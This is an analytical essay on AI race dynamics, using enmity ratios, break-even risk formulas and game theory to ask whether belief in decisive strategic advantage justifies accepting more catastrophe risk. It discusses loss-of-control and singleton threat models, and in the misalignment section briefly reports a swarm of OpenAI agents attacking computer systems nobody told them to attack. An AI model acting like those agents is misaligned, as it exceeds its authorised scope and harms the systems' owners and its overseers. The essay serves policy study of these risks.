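# Whether belief in decisive strategic advantage should raise or lower appetite for risky development

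## Decisive strategic advantage and the calculation of acceptable risk

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in *Superintelligence*, his 2014 book on machines more capable than people, and it has since become central to arguments about a race to build artificial intelligence (AI). Some company leaders and government advisers expect whoever first builds very powerful AI to gain a lead that no one can later undo. Some of them also think that such an AI could escape human control. Losing control would be a catastrophe, which here means a disaster caused by the technology that ruins both winner and loser.

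Belief in decisive strategic advantage gives an actor reasons both to accept more risk and to accept less. If the first to finish gets nearly all the benefit, second place is worth little, so a gamble that would be reckless for an ordinary product may look sensible. But an AI able to overpower every army on Earth is also about the worst thing to lose control of. Whether the belief should raise or lower an actor's risk appetite (how high a probability of catastrophe it will accept for a given gain) depends on how bad a rival's victory would be compared with a catastrophe, and on what would happen if the actor held back. Discussions of a race tend to skip both questions.

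### The definition, and the singleton

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a level of advantages "sufficient for complete world domination", according to *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's (2014) reading-group summary of the relevant chapter. A country that could win a major war only with heavy losses would not meet this definition, nor would one that merely bargains from a stronger position.

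Advocates of racing usually use other words for what Bostrom calls a "decisive strategic advantage". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has written of "robust military superiority", and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, of "decisive economic and military advantage". Mateusz's *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* treats both phrases as equivalent to Bostrom's.

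An agency with the power to dominate might not use it, but if it did, the result might be what Bostrom (2005) had earlier called a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* defines the term as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its domain. A world dictatorship would qualify, but so would a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine that enforced a few background rules and otherwise left people alone. An agency with a decisive lead in AI could create a singleton by using its technology to stop others from catching up, and Bostrom thought the result might be permanently stable.

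That permanence matters for the calculation below. A bad singleton would not face the competitors, emigration and example of better-run neighbours that bad governments face today, but a good one could permanently end dangerous arms races. The loss from a rival's victory therefore depends heavily on what the rival would do with it, which is not part of what "decisive" means.

### How a lead in AI could become decisive

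Leads in technology are common, and most fade. The White House, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), compared AI with the Industrial Revolution, when industrialising nations began to grow much faster than everyone else, and described the Trump administration as laying the groundwork for "American AI dominance". But no single country took over the world in the nineteenth century. AI Impacts, in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, concedes that there were always at least a few leading nations, which kept each other in check. AI would have to differ from earlier technologies in some way to give one country a decisive strategic advantage.

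The usual candidate for producing a decisive strategic advantage is AI that speeds up AI research. Once AI systems do that research better than people, they can build more capable successors, which can do the same. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement. In a race, it can turn a modest lead in time into an enormous lead in capability. Grace reports from Bostrom's chapter that leading projects have historically been a few months to a few years ahead of the next project, and that a faster takeoff would widen the capability gap between them.

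If each doubling of capability takes less time than the last, the ratio between a leader's capability and a follower's can grow even when the lag between them stays the same. Suppose two countries start from the same level and follow the same path, one a year behind the other. Capability takes twelve months to double the first time, six months the second time, then three months, then six weeks. After twenty-two and a half months, the leader has doubled four times and has sixteen times its starting capability. The follower, ten and a half months into its own run, has not doubled once, so the leader is more than eight times as capable. If both had kept doubling every twelve months, the leader would be only twice as capable.

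The same logic can apply to whole economies. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, from the research organisation Forethought, explores a route to decisive advantage that involves no attack. Countries that grow at the same steady rate keep their relative sizes, but if AI makes growth accelerate, the leader pulls ahead, and Forethought suggests that it could eventually produce more than 99% of world output. The leader would have to try hard to do this, Forethought adds, since technology normally spreads. A commenter on the LessWrong copy thought this condition too strong, arguing that leaks and spying happen at human speed, so if one country were making progress at 100 times the normal rate, its ideas would not reach others 100 times faster to compensate.

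A decisive military advantage would come from advances in research and manufacturing together. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner imagines automated labour pushing economic growth to tens of percent a year, with robot factories producing millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) sets out two conditions that such an advantage would have to meet. The jump in military capability must be very rapid, because rivals could match or sabotage a gradual one. It must also defeat nuclear deterrence, because the leader cannot dominate a country that can still destroy its cities. Both conditions are demanding, and it is seriously doubtful that any country could meet them.

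Even if AI could in principle give a superpower a decisive advantage, it would not follow that racing is wise. Mateusz separates that claim from three others that often accompany it: that it would be good for the United States to have this advantage, that the country could get it soon enough to justify the investment, and that pursuing it remains the best bet even after rivals react. Only the last is a reason to race, and because it compares racing with other options, assessing it requires putting values on the ways the race could end.

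### Two risks and three outcomes

A developer in a race can fail by losing to a rival or by winning with an AI that causes a catastrophe. The word "risk" often covers both, which hides the fact that reducing one may increase the other. People who call a slowdown "too risky" usually mean the risk of losing, while critics who call the race too risky usually mean the risk of an accident. *Information Hazards in AI Races* describes the choice as a trade-off between safety and performance, in which spending resources on performance raises the chance of winning and spending them on safety lowers the chance of disaster.

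With the two kinds of failure apart, three outcomes remain. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, call them a safe win, a safe loss (the rival wins and its AI stays under control) and catastrophe. Most people in the debate rank them in that order, and the dispute is about the distances between them. How far below one's own victory does the rival's victory lie, as a share of the whole drop to catastrophe? The name for that share is enmity, written e, which comes from a race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*:

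e = (value of own win − value of rival's win) / (value of own win − value of catastrophe)

An actor with e = 0 does not mind who wins, while one with e = 1 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a catastrophe. Armstrong and colleagues mention but leave aside the possibility that e exceeds 1, which would describe people who hate each other so much that they would prefer a catastrophe to the other's victory.

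Enmity (e) can be read as the highest chance of catastrophe an actor would accept in order to win, when the alternative is a certain, safe victory for its rival. An actor with an e of 0.1 would accept a chance of up to 10%.

Enmity (e) is a ratio, so it does not change when all the stakes rise by the same factor. Suppose that in an ordinary technology race, an actor's own win is worth 10 on some arbitrary scale, a rival's win 8 and a catastrophe −10. Enmity is then 2/20, or 0.1. If every value is multiplied by a thousand, enmity is 2,000/20,000, which is still 0.1. Higher stakes alone therefore give an actor no reason to accept a gamble it was right to refuse when the stakes were lower.

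The answer changes when the proportions change. Belief in decisive advantage raises the numerator, because winning brings far more and losing means living under someone else's power. If the actor values its own win at 30 and the rival's win at 0, with catastrophe still at −10, enmity jumps to 30/40, or 0.75. But suppose the actor also comes to think that a catastrophe would forfeit everything, including whatever future the winner hoped to shape, and lowers its value to −270. The denominator becomes 300 and enmity falls back to 0.1, even though the actor believes in decisive advantage as firmly as before.

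Roussel and colleagues include the same possibility in their model. They give a safe win the value 1, a safe loss 1 − W and a catastrophe −C, where W measures the winner's advantage from 0 to 1 and C has no upper limit. Enmity is then e = W/(1 + C). Even in a winner-take-all race (W = 1), enmity is only 0.5 if C is 1 and 0.1 if C is 9.

The ratio also depends on whose values are used. Katzke and Futerman model states as caring about their own survival above all, so falling under an adversary's total control is a worst case equal to human extinction, which puts e at 1. Most citizens of the same state would presumably give a lower figure if asked about their own lives and their children's, though a head of government with personal enemies abroad might not.

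### The break-even risk

Break-even risk is the probability of catastrophe at which going ahead is worth as much to the actor as the best alternative. The calculation values the actor's own safe win at 1, catastrophe at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − e. Like most of the race models, it assumes that the actor ranks gambles by their average value.

Say the actor can go ahead and win, with a probability r that its AI causes a catastrophe. This option is worth 1 − r. If the actor holds back, the rival builds the AI instead, with a probability q of catastrophe. There is a 1 − q chance of an outcome worth 1 − e, so holding back is worth (1 − q)(1 − e). Going ahead is at least as good when

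r ≤ 1 − (1 − q)(1 − e)

If a rival's own risk is 10%, an actor with an enmity of 0.5 should accept a risk of up to 55% (1 − 0.9 × 0.5). At an enmity of 0.1, the limit is 19% (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). An actor that did not care who won would go ahead only if its own risk were 10% or lower. These numbers, like the others in this section, are illustrations, not real-world estimates.

The comparison here is the same even if going ahead gives the actor only a chance of winning. In the cases where the actor would lose, the rival wins whether or not the actor goes ahead, so those cases don't affect the comparison. This assumes that the rival is no more careless when racing than when it has no competitor.

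Now change the alternative. Suppose both sides could agree to a delay, use the time for safety work, and then each win half the time at a 5% risk. The delay is worth 0.95 × (1 − e/2), because the actor gets its own win in half the safe cases and the rival's in the other half. The condition for going ahead becomes

r ≤ 1 − 0.95(1 − e/2)

and the limits fall to about 29% and 10%.

| Enmity (e) | Break-even risk if the rival builds anyway, at 10% risk | Break-even risk if a joint delay is available, at 5% risk |
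|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 19% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 29% |
| 1 | 100% | 53% |

An actor with an enmity of 0.5 that faces a 40% risk of catastrophe should therefore go ahead if its rival is certain to build, but wait if a joint delay is possible, even though its values are the same in both cases. Much of the apparent disagreement about risk appetite may be disagreement about whether China, or a competing company, would ever agree to slow down.

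The figures for the joint delay also overstate the benefit of breaking it, because they assume that the side that does so is certain to win. If the rival notices and starts racing at the same level of risk, and the odds return to even, breaking the delay gains nothing. The break-even risk is then 5%, the same as the risk under the delay, at every level of enmity below the point where losing is as bad as total catastrophe. If racing first gives a 75% chance of winning, the break-even risk is roughly 19% for an enmity of 0.5 and 7% for 0.1.

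There is also a chance that nobody builds the AI. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States sees a 10% risk of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if America does not. Either result of a Chinese project counts as a worst case. The United States builds, since 10% is less than 20%. For a state that wants only to survive, a world without superintelligence is as good as victory, so its break-even risk is 20%. If China were certain to build, the break-even risk would be 100%. A Chinese project is equally bad in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how likely China is to build.

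### When each side's choice depends on the other's

So far the rival's behaviour has been a fixed number, but in a real race the rival is making the same calculation. Game theory is the branch of mathematics that deals with such situations, and its basic idea is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no actor can gain by changing only its own. Roussel and colleagues illustrate it with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather be together than apart. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, because a friend who switched to the other would end up drinking coffee alone.

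Two games are central to the argument about AI races, and a single number can distinguish them. The table shows one side's payoffs for each combination of choices, adapted from Katzke and Futerman.

| | The other side holds back | The other side races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 (trust dilemma) or 12 (prisoner's dilemma) | 1 |

If racing alone is worth 12, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, because 12 beats 10 and 1 beats 0. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although joint restraint would have given them 10 each. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and its only equilibrium is a joint race. If racing alone is worth 2, each side prefers restraint when it expects the other to hold back, and races otherwise. This is a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt, and it has two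 equilibria, joint restraint and a joint race.

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries developing human-level AI. The gain to a country from speeding up while its rival does not is the increase in its chance of coming first, multiplied by the difference in value between first and second place. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if this gain exceeds the shared harm from the catastrophic risks of acceleration, and in a trust dilemma (which the paper calls a coordination game) if it is smaller. For example, if first place is worth 100 more than second and speeding up raises the chance of getting it from 50% to 70%, the gain is 20, so a shared harm of 15 creates a prisoner's dilemma and a shared harm of 25 creates a trust dilemma. A larger prize makes a prisoner's dilemma more likely and also raises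 enmity, while a worse catastrophe makes a trust dilemma more likely and lowers enmity.

Break-even risk marks the same boundary for a single actor. When the accident risk of racing is below the break-even level, an actor does better to race even if the other side holds back, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Above that level, an actor does better to hold back if the other side does. A 2026 post, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, calculates the boundary for a pause in which nobody builds. It is a 50% chance of catastrophe if catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is ninety-nine times as bad. How bad it would be to lose to the rival does not affect the boundary, because nobody loses the race if the pause holds.

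This last result holds only if the pause is permanent or nearly so. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a pause only slows a contest that one side will eventually win, so the fear of losing matters again. Suppose two states are evenly matched, and racing against a state that has paused would raise the chance of winning from 50% to 75%. Their condition, rewritten in terms of enmity (e), then implies that racing is worthwhile as long as its accident risk is below a third of e, which is about 17% for an enmity of 0.5 and 3% for 0.1.

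In both games, the best reply to a rival that races is to race, at least with payoffs like those in the table. A government therefore cannot tell which game it is in just from seeing its rival accelerate. In a prisoner's dilemma, an agreement has to change the payoffs to hold, for instance by punishing whoever breaks it. In a trust dilemma, each side already wants to comply if the other does, so the agreement mainly has to let each side check that the other is complying.

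## The case for accepting more risk

Few serious advocates of racing deny that AI could cause a catastrophe. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the US Marine Corps University, argues that the "Free World" must win the race to human-level AI and also avert the existential risks the winner would still face. Aschenbrenner, whose *Situational Awareness* is the fullest statement of the case, warns repeatedly of self-destruction. Advocates argue that holding back would be even more dangerous, because a rival's lasting dominance would be nearly as bad as a catastrophe, the rival will build the AI anyway, and their own side would build it more carefully.

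### A defeat that no one could reverse

In the 1991 Gulf War, an American-led coalition destroyed an Iraqi army of roughly its own size in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 troops, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. Aschenbrenner attributes the result to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because automated researchers would complete decades of military development in that time.

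Aschenbrenner is most worried about what a dictator would do after winning. No past dictatorship was permanent, but a ruler with obedient robot police, mass surveillance and near-perfect lie detection would have little to fear from coups or rebellions. Aschenbrenner writes that he doesn't know what the right values are, so he wants a world where different values can compete and people can correct their mistakes. A permanent dictatorship would end that process, as a catastrophe would. Someone with no loyalty to the United States could accept this argument, and it is probably the best reason for a high enmity (e).

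Some American officials and commentators go further. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters". Taken literally, this puts e at 1. Elgan (2026) quotes and criticises the remark in *Let's compete with China on AI social impact*. In a Washington Post column, *The AI danger that matters most?*, Thiessen (2026) argues that this race differs from the Cold War because a country that falls behind on self-improving AI may never catch up. If the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in missiles, the United States could have caught up by building more.

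Other warnings about China describe a much milder defeat. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argues that a country could win by reaching superintelligence first or by owning the freely downloadable models that everyone else builds on. He writes that China already leads in such models, with three billion downloads of its Qwen models in six months. If the United States lost that contest, it would lose money and influence but would not come under foreign rule. The appropriate level of enmity is therefore low, as in an ordinary technology race. Even Bauschard (2026), who agrees in *The Race to What?* that the United States cannot stop alone, finds the danger of a Chinese lead more asserted than demonstrated.

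### "They will build it anyway"

One side's restraint makes the world safer only if it changes what somebody builds. Aschenbrenner expects China to make an all-out effort once its government understands what is at stake. He argues that China can add electricity capacity faster than the United States and can make adequate chips. It could also steal the crucial algorithms, or a finished AI, from poorly guarded American laboratories.

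This belief is common even among people who want to slow down. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) calls for deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, but it also warns that not building AI may leave it to authoritarian powers. By December, according to Betz's *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (2026), Amodei would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China.

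The break-even formula can allow for doubt about what the rival will do. Let p be the probability that the rival builds if the actor holds back, and suppose, as Katzke and Futerman do, that a world in which nobody builds is as good as winning. For an actor that would win if it went ahead, the condition becomes

r ≤ p × [1 − (1 − q)(1 − e)]

where r is still the actor's own risk of catastrophe and q the rival's. Halving p halves the break-even risk. Advocates would object that a world without advanced AI also lacks the cures and economic growth that AI could bring, so it is worth less than a win. That would raise the limit somewhat.

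### The careful side should win

Suppose an American superintelligence would carry a 10% risk of catastrophe and a Chinese one 30%. If one of the two countries was certain to build it, even someone who did not care which country won would want America to build it first. Aschenbrenner thinks China might get through the dangerous period of rapid self-improvement faster by taking less care. If so, American restraint would leave the most dangerous part of development to the country less fit to manage it.

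This argument works only if the winner can stop the loser. If America succeeds at a 10% risk but China later builds its own system at a 30% risk, the total chance of a catastrophe is 37% (1 − 0.9 × 0.7), which is higher than the 30% if America had never built anything. An American victory lowers the total to 10% only if it prevents the Chinese project or makes it safe. Those who believe in decisive strategic advantage expect the winner to have that power. Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States use its lead to enforce safety rules on the rest of the world, as it did with nuclear technology by offering help with peaceful uses in exchange for non-proliferation.

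### How much each belief contributes

Suppose an actor has an enmity (e) of 0.1, sees a 50% chance that the rival will build (p), and puts the rival's risk (q) at 20%. Its break-even risk is 14%. If it adopts all three of the advocates' beliefs, raising e to 0.8, p to 100% and q to 40%, its break-even risk rises to 88%. For each belief, the table shows the break-even risk if the actor adopts only that belief and if it adopts only the other two.

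| Belief | Break-even risk with this belief alone | Break-even risk with only the other two |
|---|---|---|
| The rival's victory is nearly as bad as catastrophe (e = 0.8) | 42% | 46% |
| The rival will certainly build (p = 100%) | 28% | 44% |
| The rival is careless (q = 40%) | 23% | 84% |

These figures are illustrative, but others would give a similar pattern. The rival's carelessness matters a great deal to an actor that doesn't much mind who wins. It hardly matters to one that dreads the rival's victory and is certain the rival will build, because that actor considers a safe Chinese victory almost as bad as an unsafe one. With e at 0, the condition reduces to r ≤ p × q, so a developer should go ahead only if its own AI would be safer than the rival's, and safer by a wide margin if the rival might not build at all.

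### The rival can reason the same way

A Chinese adviser could make the same argument, saying that American dominance would be intolerable, that the Americans are plainly building, and that China would be more careful. Chinese reactions to the slowdown proposal suggest that the distrust, at least, is mutual. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry rejected Amodei's essay, which also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips. In Qi's *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (2026), published by the state-run Global Times, Chinese experts describe both the American calls to slow down and the refusals to stop as ways of holding China back. If both governments act on the argument, both will race, and each can point to the other as its reason.

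One reply is that two people can make the same argument when only one of them has the facts right. Aschenbrenner points to China's detention of a million Uyghurs, its suppression of Hong Kong and its censorship of private messages. Outsiders can check this record, and it does support more enmity towards the Chinese government than towards a democratic one. The reply is much weaker on safety, because neither country has a record of controlling a superintelligence, since neither has built one.

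Advocates can also say that a rival's ability to make the same argument does not refute it if the question is only what serves a country's own interest. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) represent the pro-racing view as a prisoner's dilemma, in which two countries that reason identically both race. Their shared reasoning gives neither country a reason to stop alone, though it gives both a reason to look for a way to stop together.

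A third possible reply is that a rival that thinks this way will build, so the objection confirms what the advocates said about China. This reply risks being circular, because p in the formula is the probability that the rival builds if the actor *holds back*. If China would certainly build in response to an American race, but has a 50% chance of building if America holds back, the right figure is 50%. An American government that used 100% would be justifying the race with a reaction that the race would cause. With e at 0.8 and q at 20%, this mistake would double its break-even risk from 42% to 84%.

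It is hard to say how likely China is to build superintelligence unprovoked. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, October 2026) found no public sign that China was trying to beat the United States to it, and none of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race. Aschenbrenner had argued in 2024 that China's calm proves little, because a government that has not yet seen the importance of AI can change its mind, and that it is prudent to plan for that. More than two years of rapid progress have since given China plenty of reason to change its mind, so the lack of an obvious all-out effort is now somewhat stronger evidence that it isn't racing, although a secret programme would look much the same from outside.

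Elgan lists the ways American advances reach China, including open models, recruitment, theft and distillation (training one model on another's outputs). If Chinese developers depend heavily on these, they would speed up or slow down along with American developers. Aschenbrenner's evidence about theft therefore supports tighter security more clearly than it supports racing.

### Everyone is the careful one

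Developers are also poor judges of their own caution. In a 2025 talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*), Amodei said that he and his co-founders left OpenAI because they felt its leaders were not taking the dangers seriously, although OpenAI had started with promises to do so. Whether or not they were right, the result was another company at the frontier. Each group that decides careful people should build AI adds a competitor, and competition is one of the main pressures against care.

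Amodei pointed to Anthropic's actions, not just its good intentions. Shortly before the launch of ChatGPT, Anthropic had held back the first version of its Claude model for about six months, a delay he thought had a real commercial cost. It had also funded years of research into how models work internally when that research had no commercial value. Costly choices like these are better evidence than a mission statement. But the delay also let a rival go first, and a developer whose whole case depends on winning cannot keep letting that happen.

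Even honest estimates can mislead when several developers make them separately. For example, five companies might have systems that all carry a true risk of 20%, with estimates ranging from 5% to 35%. If each goes ahead when its own estimate is below 10%, the company that builds is the one that estimated 5%, which is far too low. Rendall and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, in which the least cautious actor determines the outcome for everyone.

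David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, has suggested that coordination is unnecessary. In a post that the Washington Free Beacon's *Hey Dario* (2026) quotes with approval, he told worried companies that they could slow down on their own, and argued that liability and customers' dislike of unpredictable models already push companies towards safety. That seems right for a cyberattack whose victims can sue. But liability gives developers too little reason to prevent a catastrophe that ruined everyone, because no court would be left to award damages and no company could pay them.

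The American government's own caution is also in doubt. Rendall and colleagues write that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would be under control, and warn that an American monopoly could empower dictators at home. The risk of domestic dictatorship lowers enmity, because a victory that one's own side might abuse is worth less, which narrows the gap between winning and losing.

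### The missing option of a joint delay

The argument so far has compared going ahead only with holding back unilaterally. Mike Johnson, Speaker of the US House, made the same comparison in September 2026 when he said, as Qi reports, that the country would lose its competitive edge under a moratorium. Amodei's plan instead proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, then coordinating among companies in democracies, and finally trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments. The Washington Free Beacon replied that global pacing would mean giving up the American lead, but did not estimate how much of the lead would be lost.

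Aschenbrenner considers an agreement to avoid the contest but calls the idea "fanciful". He argues that the arms control treaties of the 1980s worked because they left each superpower with thousands of nuclear weapons, so a country that secretly built a few more gained little. A treaty that left both with none would be unstable, because the first to cheat would dominate the other. If a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a pause would be unstable for the same reason. Belief in a decisive advantage thus makes an agreement harder to keep, as well as making defeat more frightening.

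The break-even risk depends heavily on how likely an agreement is to hold. Suppose an actor with an enmity of 0.8 faces a rival who is certain to build an AI with a 20% risk unless the two agree to delay. With no hope of an agreement, the actor's break-even risk is 84%. It falls to 43% if a joint delay is certain to hold and then gives each side an even chance of winning at a 5% risk. If the delay has only an even chance of holding, and the actor is certain to lose if it fails, the break-even risk is about 64%. Certain defeat is a pessimistic assumption, because if inspectors caught cheating early, both sides would return to the race with little lost.

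A country might also be able to slow down alone without losing. In *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, written for Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that the main American advantage is in computing power. The United States has about nine times as much as China, which amounts to a lead of several years, while its lead in research is only a few months. It could limit the computing power that its companies spend on research, keep using the AI it has, and remain ahead. If Parrack is right, much of the fear that restraint means losing is misplaced, at least for the leading country.

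### No upper limit

At an enmity of 1, an actor that is certain its rival will build has a break-even risk of 100%, so it should accept even a 99% chance of disaster for a 1% chance of a safe win. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, warn that thinking similar to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control.

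Aschenbrenner's own value for enmity is probably below 1, since he says that he does not know the Chinese government's intentions and that it might behave responsibly even with superintelligence. If Chinese dominance is equally likely to be as bad as catastrophe or only a fifth as bad, enmity is 0.6. Even then, if the rival is certain to build at a 20% risk, the break-even risk is 68%, a gamble that most people would find appalling. A real chance that China won't build, or that both sides will wait, lowers the break-even risk much more than moderate views about China do.

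A government whose limit on acceptable risk is near 100% would proceed after almost any safety test result. Advocates can reply that a high limit is harmless if the actual risk is low, but no one can measure the actual risk.

### Misalignment as a reason to race

Aschenbrenner makes a coherent argument that the danger of misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals other than those its designers intended, is a reason to race early, because a larger lead would leave time for caution later. With a lead of only two months, he thinks, the United States would rush through the most dangerous stage for fear of China. With two years, it could use part of the lead to improve safety, perhaps by delaying for six months or by moving much of its computing power to alignment research. Once its victory was clear, the United States would offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits in return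 for accepting safety rules.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a different argument, that safety research depends on progress in AI. Researchers learn more from studying capable models than weak ones, and capable models can help with the research. Amodei accepts part of this. He writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when studying the available models to learn about dangerous ones was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He now considers current models a rich source of insight, and believes that spending an extra year or two at this level could greatly reduce the risk.

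Misalignment is a reason to race only if racing lengthens the lead. If both sides double their speed, a two-year lead becomes a one-year lead, because the follower needs only half as long to cover the same ground, and the leader has less time for safety work. The lead would grow if only the leader sped up, or if better security or export controls slowed China down. Security and export controls would not require the leader to take any extra risk with its own AI. The argument also requires that the winner be able to impose its rules peacefully, and Rendall and colleagues doubt that China would wait for the United States to finish.

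Finally, the leader must be willing to use its lead to slow down. Amodei in effect asked for this in September 2026, when AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had told them to attack. Thiessen, Leavy, the Washington Free Beacon and the Speaker of the House all objected that slowing down would help China. They were not being inconsistent, since none of them had promised to follow Aschenbrenner's plan. But opponents can raise the same objection at every later stage, and it will sound more persuasive as decisive advantage gets closer.

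## The case for accepting less risk

The closer an AI comes to giving its owner a decisive advantage, the more damage it could do if the owner lost control of it. Most critics of racing start from there. They grant, at least for the sake of argument, that the first country to build a superintelligence could dominate the others, and they think this is why it should be careful. An accident would destroy the advantage the country was racing to gain, and that advantage may be worth less than it seems. Waiting could make success more likely, while racing could bring on a war or a dictatorship at home.

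### What an accident would forfeit

Katzke and Futerman point out that an escaped superintelligence would threaten the state that built it. It would also end the winner's chance to shape the future. It is less obvious that a bigger prize calls for more caution. If the present situation is worth 1, a safe win V and catastrophe 0, a developer choosing between building now and never building should build if its risk of catastrophe is below 1 − 1/V. The limit is 50% if winning is worth twice as much as the present, and 90% if it is worth ten times as much. A bigger prize justifies more risk in this choice because a developer that never builds can't win the prize.

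The answer changes if the developer could win later at a lower risk. A delay that cuts the risk from 20% to 10% is worth a tenth of V. If V is 10, that equals the value of the present situation. Someone who believes in decisive advantage should therefore give up far more for a given improvement in safety than a company launching an ordinary product would.

Advocates of racing will answer that a rival could gain the decisive advantage during the delay, which would forfeit the future just as an accident would. But people living under a rival would still be alive, and might share in the new medicine and wealth. Katzke and Futerman recall that the physicist Arthur Compton thought even slavery under the Nazis better than a chance of ending mankind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also suggest that extinction may be much worse than a rival's dominance, although they leave this out of their calculations.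 If so, enmity (e) is well below 1 and the advocates' answer is much weaker, except for anyone who thinks a rival's rule would make the whole future worthless.

### Why great wealth may not justify much risk

A prize can be enormous without being worth much risk, because each addition to a person's wealth matters less than the one before. The economics paper *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023; journal version 2024) calculates how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for faster growth.

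In Jones's first model, society chooses how long to run an advanced AI. The AI raises economic growth to 10% a year, but each year there is a 1% chance that it kills everyone. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. Running the AI for another year therefore raises consumption by 10% and carries an expected loss of 6% (1% of six years' worth), so it is worth doing. If the annual risk were 2%, the expected loss would be 12%, and society should never switch the AI on.

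As people get richer, a year of life becomes more valuable compared with extra consumption. Society should stop running the AI once a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption. How soon that happens depends on the utility function, the formula that converts consumption into welfare. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, as in a logarithmic function, society should run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If each doubling adds half as much welfare as the one before, society should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk of extinction has reached 4%.

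In Jones's second model, society takes a single risk when it adopts the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and life expectancy is 100 years. The table gives the highest risk worth taking for different kinds of success. γ (gamma) measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. It is 1 in the logarithmic case, and 2 when each doubling of consumption adds half as much value as the last.

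| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Unlimited consumption at once | Growth of 10% a year and lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The 7.1% limit means refusing a 10% risk even in return for infinite wealth, because welfare has a ceiling when γ is 2. If death is worth 0 and life at today's standard of living is worth 6, life with unlimited consumption is worth only 7. That gain justifies at most a one-in-seven chance, or 14%, of losing everything. Once Jones has discounted the future, ordinary growth would deliver half of the gain anyway, which lowers the limit to 7.1%. He adds that many people consider human extinction worse than the same number of separate deaths, and they would set an even lower limit.

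Jones models a single decision-maker who chooses for everybody and has no rival, but his scale can also be applied to a race. If one's own victory brought unlimited consumption (7) and a rival's victory left living standards as they are (6), enmity would be only 1/7, or 14%. On this scale, even world domination adds little if the winner was already comfortable.

Advocates of racing can use the same curve to defend their position. Extra wealth adds less and less to welfare, while each further loss reduces it by more. A defeat that halved consumption would lower welfare from 6 to 5, a loss as large as the gain from unlimited wealth, and enmity would be 29%. If defeat cut consumption to a fifth, enmity would be 71%, before counting the loss of political freedom. A government racing to avoid ruin can therefore accept everything Jones says. His result is much more damaging to the case of a government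 or company that justifies the risk by economic growth.

### The lives of people now alive

The last column of the table weakens the case for caution. The ceiling on consumption does not limit the value of longer lives because, as Jones puts it, they are "in the same units" as the risk of extinction. Bostrom (2026) builds on this point in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, comparing the development of superintelligence to a dangerous operation on a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure the diseases that kill them, including ageing.

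His simplest calculation covers only people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching it immediately would then give them a longer life on average than never launching it, as long as the chance of annihilation was below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

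These limits are far above Jones's 2–7% because Bostrom assumes a huge gain in years of life, while Jones's lower figures assume none. It also matters that Bostrom leaves out future generations. He notes that his earlier work, which counted them, found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. In Jones's model, counting future people more heavily pushes the acceptable risk towards zero if AI brings only wealth, but above 90% if it also doubles lifespans, because future people would live longer too. The 90% result depends on a choice between adopting the AI now and never adopting it, because future generations would lose very little if longer lives arrived thirty years late.

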